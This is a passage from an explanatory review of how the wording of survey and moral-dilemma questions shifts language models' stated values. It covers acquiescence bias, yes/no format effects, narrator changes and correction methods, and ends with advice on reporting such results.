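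Patching a layer's whole output restored the original answers best, and it worked mainly in the middle and late layers. Huang and colleagues also separately patched each layer's attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. Patching either part alone restored the original answers much less, and in the larger models it mostly moved the answers towards neutral.

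This shows where a shift can be undone, but not where it begins. At the last layer, restoration has to be complete, because the model computes the answer only from the activation that the researcher has just replaced. In an early layer, the last token's activation doesn't yet contain much information about the statement, so replacing it changes little. The shift might have begun many layers earlier, at the word "not" or at the cleft, with later layers only carrying it forward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

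They also found similar patterns for all the rewrites they patched, and suggest that the shifts share a mechanism once they occur. But a late activation at the last token contains the answer whatever caused it, so this similarity is weak evidence of a common cause. To look for the cause, a researcher would need to patch the activations at the words of the statement, preferably using pairs of statements with the same number of tokens.

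For the two larger models, the experiment covers only negations and opposites, and only pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its answer. Patching then made the model answer the reversed statement as it had answered the original. These results therefore describe how a correct change of answer reaches the output, but they don't show whether an unwanted wording effect reaches it in the same way.

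### Questions that invite a "yes"

Takayama and colleagues found that many models become more likely to answer "Yes" when a question includes a phrase such as "don't you think". The models were especially likely to answer inconsistently when a question was reworded with an antonym, as with the voting-advice statements. Some of these tendencies were present before the models were trained as assistants, and later training did not fully remove them.

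Tjuatja and colleagues tested for acquiescence, the human tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, with phrases like "wouldn't you agree". Six of their nine models moved significantly towards agreement and one moved significantly away from it. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objects that it isn't always clear what a "yes" to such a question means. He therefore compared several question forms on the same material, mostly legal texts with known answers. They included "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree …?", "Do you disagree …?" and a neutral choice between "Valid" and "Void".

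In English, asking "Don't you agree" instead of "Do you agree" raised the share of "Yes" answers by 4 to 8 percentage points in all five models, which fits the result from Takayama and colleagues. In German, the same change lowered the share in four of the five models.

Braun mainly concludes that models lean towards the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement, but his published counts suggest the opposite. A consistent model that says "Yes" to "Do you agree" on 70% of the texts should say "Yes" to "Do you disagree" on the other 30%, so half its answers across both forms should be "Yes".

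| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | "Yes" over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four models lean towards "Yes", and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. Braun reached the opposite result because he compared "No" answers to the "disagree" question with "Void" answers to the neutral question, although that "No" means "Valid". Every model answered "No" less often than it had answered "Valid" to the neutral question. In his data, all five models chose the first option less often when he put it to them as a yes/no question. The yes/no wording may have made them more willing to reject that option, or the neutral question may have favoured whichever option came first.

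### The verdict, the word and its place on the page

When a model answers "no" to a yes/no question, the answer can reflect its verdict, a preference for the word "no", or a preference for that option's position in the list. Haonan Huang (2026) separates these effects in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. He gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, varied the amount of reasoning, and collected about 1.35 million answers.

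Each comparison uses two questions about the same action, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when doing so takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then:

position on the issue: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull of the answer format: b = p₊ − p₋

A model that firmly endorses the action has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so z is 1 and b is 0. A model that answers "no" to every question has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so z is 0 and b is −1.

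Huang also printed the options in both orders. The average of the two values of b is the pull of the word, and half their difference is the pull of its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, although some of its answers were unusable. Its b was −0.91 with "yes" printed first, with −0.70 from the word "no" and −0.21 from the last position. With "no" printed first, the two pulls oppose each other, so b would be −0.49.

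He then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied the question, the labels and the order independently. Any remaining preference for affirming what the question proposes, whether approval or opposition, is attachment to the verdict itself. This attachment was close to zero for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the reverse pattern, with almost no pull in the yes/no format (−0.08) but a verdict attachment of +0.42 (interval 0.27 to 0.58). The attachment also appeared with every other set of labels he tried.

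Huang concludes that a model like Luna can pass a balanced yes/no test that misses its largest bias. This depends on whether the bias exists in the yes/no format. Answering "yes" is a way of affirming, so Luna's preference of 0.42 for affirming should make it say "yes" too often. It didn't, so either an aversion to the word "yes" cancels the preference almost exactly, or the preference appears only with neutral labels. The second explanation is plausible because other effects did not carry over between formats. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, position even had opposite effects in the two formats.

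More reasoning reduced some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. But in Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position and left the effect of the word in place.

The size of a format effect also depends on how decided the model is. Huang had the models rate each action on numerical scales as well, which gives a position θ between −1 and +1 without any yes/no question. He then fitted this curve:

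p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), m is the model's susceptibility to the format, and s is how gradually its answers change as θ changes. Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.2. When the model is evenly split on a dilemma (θ = 0), the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, so b is 0.64. When it is nearly certain (θ = 0.9), they are 0.998 and 0.95, so b is 0.05.

A susceptible model can therefore look robust if the questionnaire is made up of issues on which it has firm views. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had almost no apparent bias even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were near its tipping point, so it was robust to these changes. Gemini 3 Flash also looked nearly unbiased, but only three dilemmas were near its tipping point, and the fit suggests that two large opposing effects were cancelling out.

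In a final test, the models wrote their decisions in their own words, and other models classified them. Two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. For the median configuration, the resulting positions had a correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings. For these dilemmas, much of the inconsistency came from the answer format, and the models usually committed to a decision.

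### The same quarrel, told by someone else

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, changed who tells the story. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Four models judged the conflicts, choosing from five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, nobody is, or there isn't enough information.

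Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts. For surface edits, it removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. For narrator edits, it retold the story either in the first person, without the forum's jargon and ending with "Am I at fault?", or in the third person, about "the main person". Two reviewers read 100 rewritten posts, some with other kinds of edit, and agreed that every one kept the core conflict.

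| Model | Verdict changed after surface edit | Verdict changed after narrator edit | Three runs of the original not all alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

Across all models, surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts and narrator edits changed 24.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface edits as mostly noise because their rate falls within the 4% to 13% at which three runs on the unedited version differ. That baseline is too high, because one odd answer out of three makes the runs differ, whereas the edited version is run only once and compared with the majority of the three. If a model gives its usual verdict 95% of the time and one other verdict otherwise, three runs will differ about 14% of the time, but a new run will differ from their majority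 only about 6% of the time.

Chance should therefore produce roughly a third to two thirds of the rates in the last column. For GPT-4.1, the chance rate is 1% to 3%, well below the 7.3% observed for surface edits. For DeepSeek, it is 4% to 9%, so the surface effect may be entirely due to chance. The narrator effect is far above chance for all four models.

It's less clear that the change of narrator caused the verdicts to change. The first-person version kept the original narrator and still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Both versions dropped the forum's jargon and used evaluation instructions fitted to the new format. In a separate test on unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. That test used a sample with equal numbers of each main verdict, which contains more ambiguous cases than the full set,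 so its rate isn't directly comparable with the other two. But the new instructions and the missing jargon could account for much of the change in verdicts.

### Is it still the same question?

All the versions describe the same events, so the verdict shouldn't change if it should depend only on what happened. But by the earlier test, the versions don't count as paraphrases, because a sensible person could judge them differently without contradicting themselves.

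Removing the jargon changes the question's meaning. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday might be at fault without being an "asshole", so a reader whose view stays the same could blame the narrator in one version but not the other.

Switching to the third person also changes the evidence. When a man writes that his sister screamed at him for no reason, a careful reader allows that he may have left something out. The reader has less cause for doubt if an unnamed narrator reports the same scene. After the third-person edit, the models shifted from blaming one party towards blaming both or neither. Some adjustment is defensible, but it is hard to say whether this is the right one.

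A narrator's attitude can also count as evidence. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea despite her anxiety about caffeine, and ends by asking whether he was wrong. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced that ending with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. The facts hadn't changed, but the new ending made him seem less willing to listen to her.

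Survey researchers make smaller changes of this kind when they adapt a questionnaire for a model. Libovický, for example, replaced "your life" with "human life". This turns a question about the respondent into one about people in general, and a person could easily answer the two differently.

A cleaner experiment would change only the pronouns and keep the rest of the text, the verdict labels and the instructions the same. Another version could tell the story in the third person but state that the account comes from one of the people involved. If its verdicts matched those for the first-person version, the models would be responding to the source of the story. If they matched those for the ordinary third-person version, the models would be responding to grammatical person, which would be much harder to defend as reasonable.

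## Correcting for wording and reporting the result

Researchers have five main ways to deal with a stated value that depends on the question's wording. The first four change the questions or how researchers process the answers, and the last changes the model.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many wordings | Random wording error | More prompts, each needing a check | Any slant the wordings share |
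| Balanced pairs | Equal pulls in opposite directions | A matched opposite for every item | The difference between unequal pulls |
| One neutral wording | Differences between studies | Long development and testing | That wording's own error, every time |
| Human survey answers in the prompt | Some sensitivity to paraphrase | Long prompts and suitable survey data | The model's own stated value, which it doesn't measure |
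| Training for consistency | The inconsistencies covered in training | Access to training, and a changed model | Whether the steadier answer is a better one |

### Averaging over wordings

*The Generation Gap*, which compares models' values with those of different age groups, uses the simplest remedy, averaging the scores from eight prompts for each question. Answers were inconsistent across the prompts on more than half of the survey questions. The researchers considered averaging acceptable because on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers were the most common option or one next to it.

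That standard is demanding only on longer scales. A question with two options always meets it, and a model choosing at random among four options would meet it about 85% of the time. On 45 questions, including some about economic equality and sexual freedom, fewer than four of the eight prompts produced the most common answer. An average can mislead in such cases. If three prompts get a 1, three get a 4 and two get a 2 on a four-point scale, the average is about 2.4, although six of the eight answers are at an extreme.

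The eight prompts also differ mainly in format. For example, some write an option as "1:Trust completely" and others as "1 represents Trust completely", and the question numbering varies. The researchers left the survey questions almost unchanged because sociologists had designed them carefully. Averaging answers across these prompts therefore reduces error from format, but not error from the questions' wording. To reduce that error, researchers have to average across paraphrases of each question, and a loaded word that all the paraphrases share will still affect the result.

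### Balanced pairs

A balanced pair asks about the same item twice, with opposing terms or with a statement and its reversal. If one version raises the score by a and the other lowers it by b, then:

average = position on the issue + (a − b)/2

The pulls cancel only if a and b are equal, and the shifts of +0.74 and −0.23 points in *Framing the Narrative* suggest that they often aren't. If the election-survey questions behind those figures had been neutral versions of the same items, averaging each pair would have left the score about a quarter of a point too high.

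Averaging a model's answers to a statement and its reversal can cancel a tendency to agree. Suppose a model's position is 3 on a seven-point scale, and it adds one point of agreement to every answer. It gives the original statement a 4 and the reversal a 6 instead of a 5. Reverse-coding turns the 6 into a 2, so the average is 3, which matches the model's position. The cancellation is incomplete when the scale's upper limit cuts off some of the added agreement. If the model's position is 1.5, its answer to the reversal should be 6.5 and can rise only to 7. The two scores are then 2.5 and 1, which average 1.75 instead of 1.5.

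Equal and opposite pulls on a model's underlying position also don't cancel exactly when its answers are averaged as percentages. Suppose that, in the curve Haonan Huang fitted to moral dilemmas, the position is 0.3, the susceptibility is 0.3 and s is 0.2. Without any pull from the format, the model would endorse the action 82% of the time. The two versions of the question give 95% and 50%. These average 73% rather than 82% because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%.

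Balanced pairs work best when answers are far from the ends of the scale, and the reversed statement has to be a real opposite of the original. Researchers should publish both scores as well as the average, because a large gap between the scores means the average depends heavily on the two wordings biasing answers by equal amounts in opposite directions.

### One neutral wording

If every study uses the same carefully tested wording, differences between their results can't come from the wording alone. But that wording may affect models differently, so the comparison may still be unfair. Someone also has to judge whether the wording is neutral.

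One common approach is to name both sides in the question. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) does this for several items in the World Values Benchmark, which compares models with national populations. The original survey asks how important religion is in the respondent's life, while one of Johnson's prompts asks "How important or unimportant is religion in your life?"

Even this wording has to put one side first. Johnson also tried it with "unimportant" first, and in two one-sided versions, and uses the results from PaLM, a Google model of the time, to illustrate how small changes in wording affect answers. Other items are harder to defend as neutral. One asks "Would you not like to have homosexuals as neighbours?", where "no" could mean that the respondent wouldn't like it or that they don't mind.

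Johnson's first version of the benchmark used one prompt per question. It failed basic validity checks because changes in synonyms, capital letters and punctuation produced unstable results. The final version averages 6 to 20 paraphrases of each item, then corrects for the models' habit of preferring answers such as "very important" whatever the question. To make this correction, one measures how probable each answer is without a substantive question, divides by that probability, and rescales the results to sum to one:

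adjusted p(answer) ∝ p(answer with the question) / p(answer without it)

Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03 when the prompt includes a survey item, and 0.60, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 when it doesn't. The correction divides each probability in the first set by the matching one in the second, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This lowers the first answer's probability from 0.80 to about 0.45.

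Johnson reports where two sizes of PaLM fall on the survey's cultural map at each stage. In each pair of coordinates below, the first runs from traditional to secular values and the second from survival to self-expression.

| Stage | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 0.29, 0.85 | 0.35, 0.92 |
| Averaged paraphrases | 0.59, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.72 |
| Averaged and corrected | 0.78, 0.64 | 0.78, 0.63 |

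Together, the two steps moved each model along the first axis by seven or eight times the original distance between the models. Averaging accounted for more than half of that movement. Both models moved in the same direction, so the single prompts probably shared a slant, although two models from the same family may also have shared errors.

After the correction, the two models have almost the same position. The method may have removed errors that had kept them apart, or it may have pulled both towards the same point. The second explanation is possible because the thesis describes the correction in two ways. One is the division above, and the other also multiplies each answer by a human probability taken from the World Values Survey. If a model ignored the question entirely, the first version would make its answers uniform. The second would make them match the human distribution, so the model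 would look perfectly aligned with the people surveyed.

### Human answers as context

Haller and colleagues prompted a model with one Swiss politician's real answers to 60 survey questions on policy, then asked it to answer an attitude statement as the next question in the series. They repeated this for 192 politicians elected to the national parliament. The bias score is the average probability the model gives to "yes", minus the share of politicians who said "yes".

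They measured how much this score varied across their 50 paraphrases of each statement. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points for models trained to follow instructions. For comparison, they also filled in the 60 answers with "yes" or "no" at random.

| Model | No earlier answers | Random answers | Politicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
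| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |

Giving the models earlier answers made all of them more stable, but for the 8B Llama, GPT-3.5 and OLMo, random answers worked about as well as the politicians' real ones. Most of the improvement in these three models probably came from the 60 examples of the answer format. The two larger Llama models improved more with the real answers than with random ones.

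Random and real answers often led to different bias scores, sometimes in opposite directions. The last answer before the target statement also had a strong influence. The method makes a model less dependent on the wording of the statement, but the model's score then depends on which answers come before the statement and in what order.

The bias score also measures something different from a stated value. If 62% of the politicians agree with a statement and the model confidently predicts each politician's answer correctly, its bias score is zero, even if it would reject the statement when asked directly. A model can also look biased because it predicts poorly. About 89% of the politicians agreed that digitalization offers significantly more opportunities than risks, but Llama 3.1 8B's average prediction was 73 points lower. The score doesn't show whether the model was opposed to digitalization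 or just bad at using the earlier answers.

Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on context, and that some might prefer direct answers as evidence of a model's own predisposition. Their method is useful for testing whether a model misjudges a known population, but it can't replace a direct question when the researcher wants to know what position the model expresses.

A low spread across paraphrases can mislead. Scores for the base version of OLMo, which had no instruction training, varied by only 1.9 points, the lowest figure in the study. But in the main test the model answered "no" all 1,222 times, regardless of the statement or which politician's answers it had seen.

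### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried this with GPT-3.5 on questions that have correct answers. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and save its step-by-step reasoning.
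2. Add a sentence in which the user suggests that a randomly chosen answer is correct.
3. Train the model to give the saved reasoning in reply to the altered question.

This training doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so it looks promising for opinion questions. Before training, the user's suggestion made GPT-3.5 choose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often. Training reduced this effect to 3 points on new sets of questions, compared with 16 points for a control model trained on its own replies to unaltered questions. It also reduced the average effect of eight other biases from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control.

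Training GPT-3.5 to ignore a user's suggestion didn't make it less sensitive to paraphrasing. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each test question and checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same. The entropy of GPT-3.5's answers across paraphrases was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room for improvement.

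A developer could train a model directly on paraphrases, but would have to decide which wording provides the target answer. Chua and colleagues' method needs a version of the prompt without the bias, which they point out is hard to obtain for option order because options always appear in some order. Contested terms have the same problem, since a question about migrants has to call them something. If a developer trains a model to answer questions about "illegal immigrants" as it answers those about "undocumented migrants", the answers will agree, but they will all carry whatever slant the second term introduced.

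Rewarding agreement alone can also teach a model to give the same answer to every question, as with the medical image model that learned to answer "Yes" each time. Even successful training doesn't correct a measurement of the original model, because the trained model is a different model and needs its own test.

### More consistent without better judgement

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found that a model can become more consistent without getting better at related tasks. They trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical perspectives, then compared them in pairs and earned a reward for the arguments it judged better.

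The researchers tested the model before and after training. They also tested the untrained model with four example answers in its prompt, chosen to demonstrate the desired behaviour.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
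| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training more than halved the number of verdicts that changed with the order of the options. But the model sided with the narrator about as often as before, accepted the user's framing slightly more often and did slightly worse on fables. With the four examples, the verdicts were even steadier and the model sided with the narrator less often, but it accepted the user's framing much more often. Even arbitrary examples reduced the order effect to 4.3%, much as random answers had stabilized the smaller models in the Swiss study.

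De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded good arguments, so their experiment doesn't test what happens when developers reward consistency itself. The consistency test changed the order of the options but not their wording. Two variants of the training produced the same broad pattern, but the team trained only one size of model and ran each variant once.

The evidence that judgement didn't improve has limits too. Choosing the moral of a fable tests reading comprehension as well as moral judgement. The model also scored its own acceptance of users' framing. A larger model confirmed that this acceptance increased, but the two often disagreed about individual replies. The results still support the main claim that order consistency can improve while other qualities stay the same or get worse.

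The improvement didn't carry over even to a closely related task. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%. A consistency figure therefore applies only to the task and the kind of change tested.

A consistent answer can also be wrong. A model might answer under every wording that it treats two political parties equally, but write more favourable essays about one of them. Or, like the base version of OLMo, it might be consistent because it always gives the same answer. More paraphrases wouldn't expose the first problem, and they would expose the second only if the researcher also varied the items.

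### What to report

A report on a model's stated values should show what the researcher corrected, because readers can't judge the correction otherwise.

| Information | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Wordings | Every item paraphrase and instruction in full, with the answer options and their order |
| Equivalence | Who or what checked the paraphrases, by what standard, and which ones failed |
| Variances | Item, wording and sampling variance in scale units, with the number of wordings and runs |
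| Results | The score for each wording, each item and the whole questionnaire, before and after any correction |
| Invalid answers | Their rate for each wording, and the rule for handling them |
| Model and method | Exact version, dates of the test, temperature, and how the researcher read the answers |

Even small choices about how to handle unusable replies can change the result. *The Generation Gap* includes a table that lists each kind of unusable reply and how the researchers handled it. For instance, when a model gave two different answers to the same question, they kept the first. Another team could reasonably count that reply as invalid and use the table to work out where its results might differ.

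Johnson provides a summary sheet with the benchmark's purpose, test dates, measures and their limits, and reports the models' positions before and after each correction. But the thesis prints only one representative wording for most items, and it gives the number of paraphrases per item as 6 to 20 in one place and 6 to 12 in another. Google has since withdrawn the PaLM versions in the study, so nobody can rerun the test, and anyone checking the result would need the full set of prompts and replies.

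### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a study reports that "model X favours raising inheritance tax, with 72% agreement", based on one prompt. The researcher's records show 100 replies, of which 59 agreed, 23 disagreed and 18 refused to answer. These records support a narrower statement:

> On 3 October 2026, the 1 September version of model X agreed in 59 of 100 replies to the prompt "Inheritance tax should be higher. Agree or disagree?" It disagreed in 23 and refused in 18. Of the 82 valid replies, 72% agreed (95% interval: 61% to 81%). The interval covers only chance variation in replies to this prompt at temperature 1.0.

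To say more about the issue, the researcher has to test more wordings. Suppose they write 26 and ask two reviewers whether someone could consistently agree with one and disagree with another. The reviewers reject six. Of the remaining 20, ten say "inheritance tax" and ten say "death tax", the term that opponents prefer. The researcher asks each one 30 times and can now write:

> Model X's answer on raising inheritance tax depends on what the question calls the tax. Agreement was 68% across ten wordings with "inheritance tax" (95% interval 60% to 76%) and 44% across ten with "death tax" (36% to 52%). The model refused in 18% of replies under each term. Counting refusals as disagreement would lower the two figures to 56% and 36%, and counting them as agreement would raise them to 74% and 54%. With "agree" scored as 1 and "disagree" as 0, wording variance was 0.017 and sampling variance was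 0.23. Two reviewers accepted 20 of 26 wordings as equivalent. The appendix lists all 26 wordings, the results for each accepted one, and the model settings.

The intervals account for both wording error and chance. The sampling variance looks large next to the wording variance partly because each reply can only be 0 or 1. When replies to a wording split evenly, the sampling variance is 0.25, the highest possible. The statement omits item variance because the study covers only one item.

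The second statement omits the claim that the model "favours" a higher tax. The model usually agrees when the question uses "inheritance tax", but when it uses "death tax", the interval for the agreement rate includes 50%. The overall average is 56%, but this study can't establish that the effects of the two terms cancel out.
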